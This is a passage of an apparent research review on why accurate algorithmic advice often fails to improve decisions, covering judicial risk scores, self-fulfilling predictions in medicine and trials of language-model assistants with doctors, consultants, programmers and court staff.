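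The best evidence on blame comes from American courts, where many judges see *risk scores*, which estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that the public can see a judge's mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. Judges who fear blame therefore have a reason to be too harsh.

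*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied what happened when Kentucky gave judges some protection. The state already used a score from 0 to 24 to predict whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested before trial. Judges saw only whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail (a payment for release from jail) from defendants with low or moderate risk. The scoring method did not change. Just before the law, 90% of cases had low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32% of those defendants without money bail.

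Albright compared cases just below the high-risk threshold, where judges now received a recommendation, with cases just above it, where they did not. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring, so part of the change may have come from the predictions. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone made judges 30% to 40% more likely to release defendants near the threshold without money bail. Release without money bail also increased by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had none of the risk factors. Judges had little need for a score to see that these people were low-risk, so new information is unlikely to explain the increase.

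Albright thinks the recommendation worked because it moved some of the blame from the judge to the legislature. That fits the results, but the judges may instead have been following what the legislature wanted, or doing what required the least justification. Albright's comparison does not distinguish between these explanations. Under any of them, a recommendation can change decisions without giving anyone new information.

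Detention changed less than bail decisions did. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose only from 63% to 67%. Some defendants who no longer had to pay bail would probably have paid it and been released anyway. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute writes that the Kentucky tool increased racial disparities in release. Albright's estimates concern bail decisions, so they do not show whether more defendants reoffended.

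Recommendations can make decisions harsher too. American immigration officers almost never overrode a risk tool's recommendation to detain someone, according to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, which suggests that they may have had little independence. Albright cites a study by Hausman in which the officers' release rate fell by half after the agency removed the tool's recommendations to release people. But the agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not account for the whole drop.

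### Risk scores in sentencing

In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a risk score meant to divert the lowest-risk 25% of eligible nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. It used age, criminal record, employment and other facts to predict whether someone would be convicted of another serious crime within three years of returning to the community. Judges could ignore the score. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared sentences before and after the change, using offenders ineligible for a score as a control group.

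The score influenced judges. Offenders just inside the low-risk group were six percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just outside it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of the score-based recommendations for an alternative punishment. They imprisoned more high-risk offenders and fewer low-risk ones, so total imprisonment did not change.

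Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the score reduced reoffending, as it should have if it had helped judges imprison the people most likely to reoffend. One reason is that judges were often lenient towards young offenders, who are more likely to reoffend. The score still raised young offenders' chance of imprisonment by four percentage points relative to older offenders, but the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

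The score did not measurably change racial disparities across the state, but disparities grew in the courts where it had the most influence. Black offenders had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white offenders than with Black offenders who had the same score.

Virginia is a weak test of accurate advice because the score was not very accurate. Even Stevenson and Doleac's own model explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Judges could also already see some of what the score captured, such as a long criminal record.

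Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only recommend longer sentences, yet their sentences became shorter on average. Officials who looked only at the score's accuracy would not have predicted this. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score let judges be lenient with less fear of a scandal if the offender committed another crime. This explanation is speculative, but it resembles Albright's for Kentucky.

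### A randomised study of bail decisions

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that they believe was the first randomised trial of risk scores in real courts. In a random half of the hearings, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula turned the scores into a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the defendant on a promise to return. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer also saw the scores, so the scores could affect their arguments as well as the judge's own view.

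It is hard to check whether the judge decided correctly, because nobody knows how a defendant who had to post bail would have behaved without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) solves part of this problem by using the random assignment. Suppose each half has 1,000 defendants, and about the same unknown number in each would behave well if released without bail. If the judge releases 600 of these people without bail when the score is not shown and 620 when it is, the score has prevented 20 unnecessary bail decisions, whatever the unknown number is.

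In 1,891 cases from the trial, the judge disagreed with the recommendation 30% of the time without seeing it and 25% of the time after seeing it. But seeing it did not significantly change the judge's error rate or the share of defendants who had to post bail, which was about 25% either way.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the court had always followed the tool. No court did this, so they could only calculate a range for the error rate. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and following it would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judge did, especially on non-white defendants. The language model Llama 3 also recommended bail too often when the researchers gave it the same facts.

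How the tool compares with the judge depends on how we weigh the two kinds of error. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who fails to appear. Below that ratio, it is unclear from the evidence which was better. The tool was not clearly better at any ratio that Ben-Michael and colleagues tried, from 0.01 to 100.

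These results come from fewer than half of the trial's cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final report, which also found that the scores changed decisions. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% avoided cash bail when the score was available, compared with 58% when it was not. Yet 28% of all defendants whose scores were available committed a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% of the others. The scores had no significant effect on missed court dates, time in jail or racial disparities either.

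Griffin and colleagues give two likely explanations. The scores did not predict behaviour well in Dane County, and bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without bail but not if they had to post it, so even perfect predictions could have changed the behaviour of only those defendants. In this respect, the trial resembles the kidney-alert trials, in which doctors learned about a risk they could do little to reduce.

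### When a departure is not an error

These studies mostly measure success by whether defendants reoffend or appear in court, but judges may reasonably care about other things. In sentencing, they have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less responsible for what they do. A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high risk score may know the risk and accept it. In the version of their paper published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac find that following every recommendation would have reduced imprisonment but lengthened sentences for young people. We can't judge from statistics alone whether that would have been an improvement.

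This reply defends the judges, but it does not show that more accurate advice would help. If judges are pursuing a different goal from the one the score predicts, a more accurate score may not change their decisions much.

The reply is also weaker for bail than for sentencing, because the legal purpose of bail is to make sure that defendants return to court and do not endanger the public, which leaves less room for other aims. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most were no more accurate than if they had overridden it at random. The judge in the Wisconsin results did better than the tool, but the two findings do not necessarily conflict. The courts and tools were different, so one tool may have been better than the other, and a minority of the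 bail judges did beat the algorithm.

Some departures are hard to justify by either standard. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that judges who depart from recommendations often penalise criminal history more than the tool does. The tool already counts that history, so these judges may be counting it twice. Concern for young people also cannot explain why judges in Virginia gave high-scoring white offenders more leniency than Black offenders with the same score.

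Courts could learn more about judges' aims by asking for their reasons at sentencing. Virginia required a written explanation only for sentences outside the recommended range. A low risk score widened that range to include alternatives to jail, but jail remained within it. Judges who jailed low-risk offenders did not have to explain why, so researchers have to guess their reasons from the pattern of sentences.

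## Predictions that make themselves come true

Organisations that monitor an AI in use mostly check its accuracy. They compare its predictions with what happened and investigate if the match gets worse. This protects people only if any harm would show in the accuracy figures, which is the seventh premise. But predictions change how people act, and those actions can change the outcomes that the organisation later uses to judge the predictions.

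A *self-fulfilling prediction* causes the outcome it predicts. If doctors stop treating a patient because a model predicts death, the patient may die for lack of treatment, which can make a harmful model look accurate. A *self-defeating prediction* prevents the outcome it predicts. If a model's warning leads a nurse to act in time, the predicted outcome doesn't happen, which can make a useful model look inaccurate.

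### The radiotherapy example

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because the treatment has side effects, so it decides to treat only the patients likely to live longest. Researchers use the centre's records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients who benefited from it.

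Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 80 of the slow group and 50 of the fast group survive six months. Without it, 80 of the slow group still survive, but only 30 of the fast group do.

| | Everyone treated | Only the slow group treated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow group: survived, died | 80, 20 | 80, 20 |
| Fast group: survived, died | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
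| Overall survival | 130/200 = 65% | 110/200 = 55% |
| Sensitivity: share of survivors in the slow group | 80/130 = 61.5% | 80/110 = 72.7% |
| Specificity: share of deaths in the fast group | 50/70 = 71.4% | 70/90 = 77.8% |
| AUC: average of sensitivity and specificity | 0.66 | 0.75 |

This model makes only two different predictions, so its AUC equals the average of its sensitivity and specificity. The new policy causes 20 more deaths, all among patients whose predicted survival was worse, so the model separates patients who survive from those who die better than before.

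If the centre had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from the slow group, it would have spared 100 patients the side effects with no additional deaths, and the AUC would have stayed at 0.66. Anyone comparing the two policies by AUC would choose the harmful one.

### When a rising AUC means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can do harm while its AUC holds steady or rises, and work out when this happens. Their theorem assumes that:

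- doctors previously treated everyone or no one
- they now treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, which includes some patients and excludes others
- the model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as whether the tumour grows fast, and the treatment and outcome are also yes-or-no
- the share of patients with that feature stays the same.

Under these conditions, only one group's treatment changes. The AUC rises if the two groups' outcomes move further apart and falls if they move closer together. Anyone who knows which group's treatment changed can therefore tell from the AUC's rise or fall whether that group did better or worse.

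| Treated before | Treated now | Whose treatment changes | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | Patients likely to do well | Patients likely to do badly lose it | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients likely to do well | Patients likely to do well gain it | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | High-risk patients | Low-risk patients lose it | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | High-risk patients | High-risk patients gain it | Harm | Benefit |

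The radiotherapy example is in the first row. The last row covers many warning systems, which direct a new treatment to high-risk patients. For these systems, a falling AUC is a sign that patients are benefiting.

Using a model to choose who gets treated can harm patients while raising the model's AUC, however accurate it was on past patients. Suppose a treatment helps everyone at least a little, and a hospital that used to treat everybody now reserves it for patients the model predicts will do well. The patients who lose the treatment will do worse, as predicted, so the AUC will rise.

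"Harm" here means only that the predicted outcome gets worse. This definition leaves out side effects and the effects of giving a scarce treatment to someone else. A hospital that is short of ventilators may save the most lives by giving them to patients who are predicted to do well, even though the patients it turns away do worse.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated the results for thousands of hypothetical patient populations to see whether the problem requires unusual circumstances. They varied how common the feature was, how well it predicted the outcome and how much the treatment helped or hurt each group. Some harmful policies raised the AUC even when treatment effects were moderate, and some of the increases exceeded 0.1.

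In the 2023 preprint *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, the AUC rose or stayed the same in all 1,560 cases where treatment made the outcome more likely in both groups. It fell in all 1,508 cases where treatment made the outcome less likely in both. Where treatment had opposite effects in the two groups, the AUC rose or stayed the same in about a third of cases. The researchers chose which populations to include, so these counts don't measure how often the problem occurs in real hospitals.

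Real hospitals also seldom meet the theorem's conditions, because they rarely treat everyone or no one, most models use many features, and doctors don't always follow a threshold. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore suggest using the table to look for harm from models that hospitals adopted without proper testing, not to evaluate new ones. But one realistic counterexample is enough to refute the premise that harm must lower the AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also point out that American and European drug regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses mostly on predictive performance.

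### What calibration can reveal

In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration would have revealed a change. The model predicted a 50% chance of survival for patients in the fast group, but only 30% survived once they no longer received radiotherapy.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, a model can be well calibrated both before and after deployment only if using it had no effect on the outcome. In that case, each group either kept the same treatment or was unaffected by the change. For the radiotherapy model to stay calibrated, half of the fast group would have to survive without radiotherapy, which would mean radiotherapy had never helped them live longer.

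They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. This is too strong if the treatment has drawbacks. Withdrawing radiotherapy from the slow group would leave the model perfectly calibrated, but it would also spare those patients the side effects. However, if a model is meant to improve the outcome it predicts, perfect calibration after deployment means that it has failed.

Poor calibration is also hard to interpret. Fewer survivors than predicted could mean that the model is doing harm, or that the hospital has started to receive sicker patients. The usual response, retraining the model on recent data, would hide the harm in the radiotherapy example. The new model would correctly give the fast group a 30% chance of surviving. It would have perfect calibration and an AUC of 0.75, but the centre would still be withholding treatment from the patients who need it.

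*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood when the lungs fail. In its hypothetical example, a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives a 9% chance to a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Such patients then die without ECMO, and the retrained model gives them a 0% chance. If the technology later improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer tries ECMO on them.

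### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Balcarcel and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which a model warns that a patient with sepsis will soon have dangerously low blood pressure, staff give fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure stays normal. The warning is useful, but an accuracy check would count it as a false alarm.

For example, suppose a model correctly estimates that 100 patients have a 40% risk of low blood pressure and another 900 have a 5% risk. Without warnings, 85 patients would develop it. Staff treat the 100 high-risk patients and reduce their risk to 10%, so only 55 develop it. The model has helped to prevent 30 cases, but 90% of its warnings now look false and its AUC has fallen from 0.70 to 0.54. If treatment had reduced the high-risk patients' risk to 5%, the AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance.

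A hospital that judged the model by these figures might turn it off, and the 30 cases would return. Retraining could have the same effect, because the new model would learn that these patients have only a 10% risk, and staff might stop treating them.

A randomised trial in Taiwan, with 39 doctors and 15,965 patients, shows this on a smaller scale. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI that estimates a patient's risk of death from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. For about half of the patients, doctors received a message if the AI found a high risk. For the rest, the AI scored the recordings but the doctors did not see the results. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others.

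Mainly high-risk patients benefited. *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives* reports that 16% of them died when doctors received the alerts and 23% died when they did not. We can estimate from the published percentages that the AI had flagged about 46% of the patients who died in the group without alerts, but only 40% of those who died in the group with them. If we treat the flag as a yes-or-no prediction, its AUC was about 0.70 without alerts and 0.66 with them. The AI therefore looked less accurate in the group it helped.

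It is less clear why the alerts worked. Rohan Khera, a cardiologist quoted in *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (Merschel, 2023), suggests that the extra time and tests doctors gave these patients may have mattered more than the predictions. Deaths from heart conditions among high-risk patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, which accounts for only about a third of the total reduction in deaths.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that successful treatment could also help explain poor results like those of Epic's first sepsis model. That could be true only if staff acted on the model's scores and prevented sepsis, so a low AUC alone is not evidence of success.

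### Accurate predictions of avoidable outcomes

Predictions that influence what they predict are called *performative*. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a widely read economic forecast would change what people did and so turn out wrong. Other scholars replied that at least one possible forecast would still be correct after people reacted to it, as long as small changes in the forecast caused only small changes in the outcome.

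In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues extended the problem to machine learning by studying what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on data that its earlier versions have influenced. Researchers in this field look for models that work well on the data that results from their use (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026). But such a model may not benefit anyone. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Perdomo proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how much the predictions influence them, but finds that these accurate predictions are often undesirable.

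In the radiotherapy example, suppose the centre treats anyone with at least a 40% predicted chance of survival. If the model predicts a 50% chance for the fast group, the centre treats them and 50% survive. If it predicts 30%, the centre does not treat them and 30% survive. Both models are perfectly calibrated, and retraining would change neither. The model that predicts 30% has the higher AUC, even though it leads to 20 more deaths per 100 patients in the fast group.

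### Evidence from patients whose treatment doctors may stop

The evidence that AI systems already in use have caused this kind of harm is mainly theoretical. The best-documented cases involve older risk scores and doctors' own predictions about patients who are likely to die.

One such score, the ICH Score, predicts deaths within 30 days of bleeding in the brain. *Do-not-resuscitate orders and predictive models after intracerebral hemorrhage* (Zahuranec, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2010) compared its predictions with what happened to 487 patients. About 35% had an early do-not-resuscitate order, which tells staff not to try to restart the patient's heart. Patients with these orders often get less intensive care in general.

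| | Predicted to die | Died |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All patients | 39.9% | 42.7% |
| With an early order | 64.8% | 83.5% |
| Without an early order | 26.6% | 20.8% |

The score was too optimistic about patients with an early order and too pessimistic about the others. It looks fairly accurate overall only because these errors offset each other. This pattern is consistent with a self-fulfilling prediction but doesn't prove one, because doctors may write these orders for patients who are sicker in ways the score does not measure.

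*Full medical support for intracerebral hemorrhage* (Morgenstern, Zahuranec and colleagues, 2015) followed 109 patients whom doctors at five American hospitals planned to give full treatment for at least five days. The ICH Score predicted that 50% would die within 30 days, but only 20.2% did. After 90 days, 27% of the patients had died, 43% had moderately severe or severe disability, and 30% could walk unaided.

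Continued treatment may not explain the whole difference. The study left out patients with early do-not-resuscitate orders, who were older and more deeply unconscious. The score was also more than ten years old, and care had improved. *The Intracerebral Hemorrhage Score* describes another group of patients, in which 71% of those with a score of 4 died instead of the predicted 97%, even though doctors had withdrawn care from more than half of all the patients in the group who died. Better care probably explains some of the gap in both studies.

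Doctors face the same problem with patients who remain unconscious after cardiac arrest. If they predict that a patient will never recover and withdraw life support, the patient dies. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* points out that nobody can then learn whether the prediction was wrong.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 experts to review 1,431 deaths, most of which followed the withdrawal of life support. The experts estimated each patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. In 64% of cases at least one expert estimated a chance of 1% or more, and in 16% all of them did. All of them estimated 10% or more in only 18 cases. These estimates may be too low, because the experts knew that the patients had died and had learned to make such predictions without finding out when they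 were wrong.

A German study is more reassuring. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients who were still unconscious after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. Single tests were sometimes wrong. Five of the 29 patients who had their eye reflexes tested in the first week and later recovered well had an unfavourable result. But no patient with two or more unfavourable results within two weeks recovered well. This suggests that doctors who wait for several bad signs are usually right. However, the study excluded patients whose doctors withdrew life support early, and the doctors treating the others knew the test results.

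Doctors can make self-fulfilling predictions less likely by waiting. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Intracerebral Hemorrhage* advises waiting at least 48 to 72 hours before making predictions about most patients with bleeding in the brain. Researchers can also build scores from data on patients who received full treatment, as they did for the max-ICH score described in *Prognostication after intracerebral hemorrhage*. These scores estimate what will happen if treatment continues, which doctors and families need to know when deciding whether to stop it. Balcarcel and colleagues similarly recommend AI models that predict a patient's outcome under a specified treatment.

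## Which mechanisms apply to language-model assistants

Most of the advisers described so far produce a score, a warning or a choice between fixed options. A language-model assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, answers whatever its user types. Some of the ways accurate advice can fail apply directly to assistants, and others apply only by analogy. One applies to assistants but hardly arises with risk scores.

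### How an assistant differs from a risk score

Two doctors can get different advice about the same patient from a language-model assistant, because it often has only the information its user has written. A kidney alert uses blood tests from the hospital's records, so it gives the same output whoever is on duty. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, point out that users must first work out what to ask for, which is hard when their aim is vague and the output varies. They consider it unclear how far research on older decision aids applies to these tools.

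An assistant also gives arguments, which can make a wrong answer more convincing. It covers a wide range of tasks and may fail at one while succeeding at another that seems just as hard. It may do the work itself, as when a programmer asks for a function and gets finished code, which can take longer to check than a yes-or-no answer.

Working from the user's description also makes the assistant's evidence overlap with the user's, which is easy to miss. Suppose a doctor who suspects pneumonia describes a patient's cough and fever but leaves out a swollen leg, which could point to a blood clot. The assistant agrees that pneumonia is likely. The doctor may take this as a second opinion, although the assistant saw only the evidence the doctor selected. Exam questions like those in ChatBench can't test for this, because they already contain all the relevant facts.

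### What users leave out

The clearest evidence of failed communication comes from members of the public seeking medical advice. Adlam's *LLM chatbots look smart in tests* describes a randomised study that Bean and colleagues published in February 2026. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults ten medical scenarios written by doctors. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024, and the others used whatever sources they normally would.

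When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used their usual sources. The gap was smaller when choosing what to do next, such as calling an ambulance or waiting. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases, while their users did so in fewer than 44.2%.

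Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading information in return. EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* reports that neither benchmark scores nor tests with simulated patients predicted how badly real users would do.

A better score on complete descriptions might help these users very little. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of them describe their case fully. The model suggests the right condition in 95% of those conversations and 45% of the others, or 70% overall. If users then pick the right condition from its suggestions half of the time, 35% end up with the right answer. Raising the 95% to 100% would raise that figure to only about 36%. Getting a full description from every user would raise it to almost 48%.

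A model that gives better answers than an expert can still be worse at asking questions. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 language models with psychiatric experts and trainees in consultations with simulated patients. The best models scored higher than the experts for the rigour of their diagnoses (3.14 against 2.54) and the suitability of their treatments (3.48 against 2.96). But they scored lower for interviewing (3.72 against 4.25), because the experts gathered information more efficiently and with a clearer purpose. The result may not hold for real patients, who can be harder to interview.

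### Doctors diagnosing with a language model

An early trial found almost no benefit from giving doctors GPT-4, even though doctors know which facts matter and so should lose less information in communication. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports that 50 doctors diagnosed difficult written cases with either GPT-4 or conventional resources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

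When GPT-4 worked alone, the researchers wrote its prompts, so part of that gap may come from better prompting. The rest probably comes from doctors rejecting good suggestions or not asking for them. GPT-4 is also a very old model by the standards of late 2026.

Later trials have found a small average benefit. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 doctors, who used models such as GPT-4 and AMIE, a medical model from Google. Assistance improved accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29). An updated version, covering 42 studies up to June 2026, found an effect of 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27), according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026). If doctors' scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, that would be a gain of about three points.

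The average barely changed as the number of studies nearly tripled, even though models improved a great deal over that time. This is weak evidence that better models alone don't help doctors much more. Trials take a long time to publish, so many of the recent ones may have tested old models. Most of the studies were preprints or took place in simulated settings, and results varied with the model and the medical specialty.

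Doctors with an AI assistant tend to do slightly better than doctors without one, but may still do much worse than the assistant alone. That gap did not appear in the trial of Prof. Valmed that MedPage Today reported, where the software alone did no better than the doctors who used it.

### Consultants with convincing wrong answers

The best-known case of people doing worse with AI than without it comes from management consulting. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers wrote tasks for both sides of what they call the *jagged frontier*, the uneven boundary between what an AI can and cannot do well.

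About half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks involved in developing and selling a new shoe. GPT-4 could do these tasks well. The other consultants had to decide which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The answer seemed clear from a spreadsheet, but details in interviews with employees changed it. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the instructions, the data and the interviews, it reached the wrong conclusion.

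Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short course on writing prompts.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shoe tasks: quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: correct answer | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brand case: time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
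| Brand case: quality of the argument, from 1 to 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

GPT-4 helped almost all the consultants on the shoe tasks, and it helped the weaker ones most. On the brand case, it made consultants much more likely to be wrong. Assuming it corrected nobody who would have been wrong alone, about one in six of the consultants who would have been right alone ended up wrong. Among those who had also taken the course, the share was nearly three in ten.

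Training people to use an assistant can apparently make them rely on it too much. The difference between the GPT-4 groups with and without training is only borderline significant, so the training may have done no additional harm. But it didn't prevent overreliance, perhaps because it taught consultants how to get good output without teaching them where GPT-4 fails. Consultants with GPT-4 also finished sooner, which suggests that some did less of the analysis themselves.

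Even among consultants whose recommendation was wrong, those with GPT-4 scored 1.4 to 1.8 points higher on how well they argued for it. The graders who scored the arguments did not know the right answer. Like a risk score, an assistant can mislead the person who reads its output, but it can also help that person mislead a manager or a client.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose the brand case after several rounds of testing because GPT-4 failed at it, so the study doesn't measure how often consultants meet such a case. They also used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and a model from late 2026 might well solve it. But current models still do some tasks poorly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute. None of them, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were among the strongest available, met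 the institute's standard for its own employees.

People also seem slow to adjust to an assistant's failures. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, 577 people watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams, then bid for the chance to use it and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If participants had expected the success rate they had just seen, bids of about 45, 35 and 25 cents would have made sense. Part of the gap may be reasonable, since participants now had to write their own prompts.

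Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones, because failing at something easy is more surprising. But the average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. Users may readily accept uneven performance, which is safe only if they also learn where the AI tends to fail.

### Programmers who know more than the assistant

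Advice can also take more time than it saves. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose the tasks on which the programmers could use AI. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor.

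The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The quality of their work was similar with and without it. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed the cut had been 20%.

The argument that optional advice can't hurt depends on people ignoring it when it doesn't help. These programmers were free not to use the AI, but they didn't know that it was slowing them down. METR (2026) has since cited the gap between their belief and the AI's actual effect, about 40 percentage points, as a reason to doubt surveys in which people report large gains from AI.

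Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI. The AI was also unreliable, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The projects were large, with more than a million lines of code on average, and the programmers already knew them well. Much of what they knew was not written down, so the AI couldn't use it. Consistent with this, AI slowed them down more on problems they knew better. The study was too small to establish how much each cause contributed.

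A follow-up with newer tools, METR (2026), gave a different result. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 programmers, starting in August 2025. Ten programmers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with a plausible range from 15% less to 9% more.

The true time savings are probably larger. Many programmers did not take part because they would no longer work without AI, even for pay. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the change, but believes that AI now speeds these programmers up.

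Programmers who work faster can still create more work for others. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites Faros AI data on 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams. Individual programmers became more productive, but code review time, bugs per programmer and incidents per change all grew several times faster than their productivity. More code per programmer would explain some of the additional bugs, but not the higher rate of incidents per change. The data are observational, so other changes at these firms may have contributed.

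### Court reviewers who did better than either

In some work, an assistant can see all the evidence and users can check its answers quickly. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied such a case at the Superior Court of Los Angeles in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. When someone doesn't respond to a debt lawsuit, the company that bought the debt can ask to win by default. Court staff have about four minutes to check whether each request meets more than a dozen legal requirements.

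The researchers built an assistant on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. For each requirement, it finds the relevant pages, extracts quotations and tables, confirms that they appear in the court files, and only then recommends an answer. The user can click through to the highlighted passage.

After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, half of the students with the assistant and half without. They judged seven groups of requirements. On average across the groups, students alone were right 88.4% of the time, the assistant alone 92.7% and students with the assistant 93.7%. The assisted students did better than both the unaided students and the assistant on six of the seven groups, although their lead over the assistant was not statistically significant. They also worked 26% faster than the unaided students.

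Someone who approved everything would have scored about 93.8%, so counting the defects is more informative. We can estimate the counts from the published rates.

| | Students alone | Students with the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defects caught, out of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| False alarms | 144 | 76 |
| Total errors in 1,428 judgements | 166 | 90 |

The assistant therefore mainly prevented false alarms, but students who used it also caught more defects. They rejected most of its wrong recommendations, though they accepted some in cases that unaided students would have judged correctly.

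The combination of higher accuracy, less time and no loss against either baseline is rare. One likely reason for it is that checking a quotation is much quicker than searching 55 pages for it. In the brand case, consultants would have had to redo the analysis to check GPT-4's conclusion. The court files also contained everything the assistant needed, unlike the patients' descriptions in Bean and colleagues' study.

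The students were new to the task and had ten minutes per case, so staff with four minutes might check less carefully. But the court has more to gain, because it had rejected none of the requests in a random sample, even though six had defects serious enough to prevent a judgment.

### Which mechanisms have direct evidence

| Mechanism | Evidence for language-model assistants | Expected effect compared with a risk score |
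| --- | --- | --- |
| The user leaves out important facts | Direct, from medical advice and programming | Much stronger |
| People weigh advice poorly | Direct, mostly from exam questions | Similar, with more hidden overlap |
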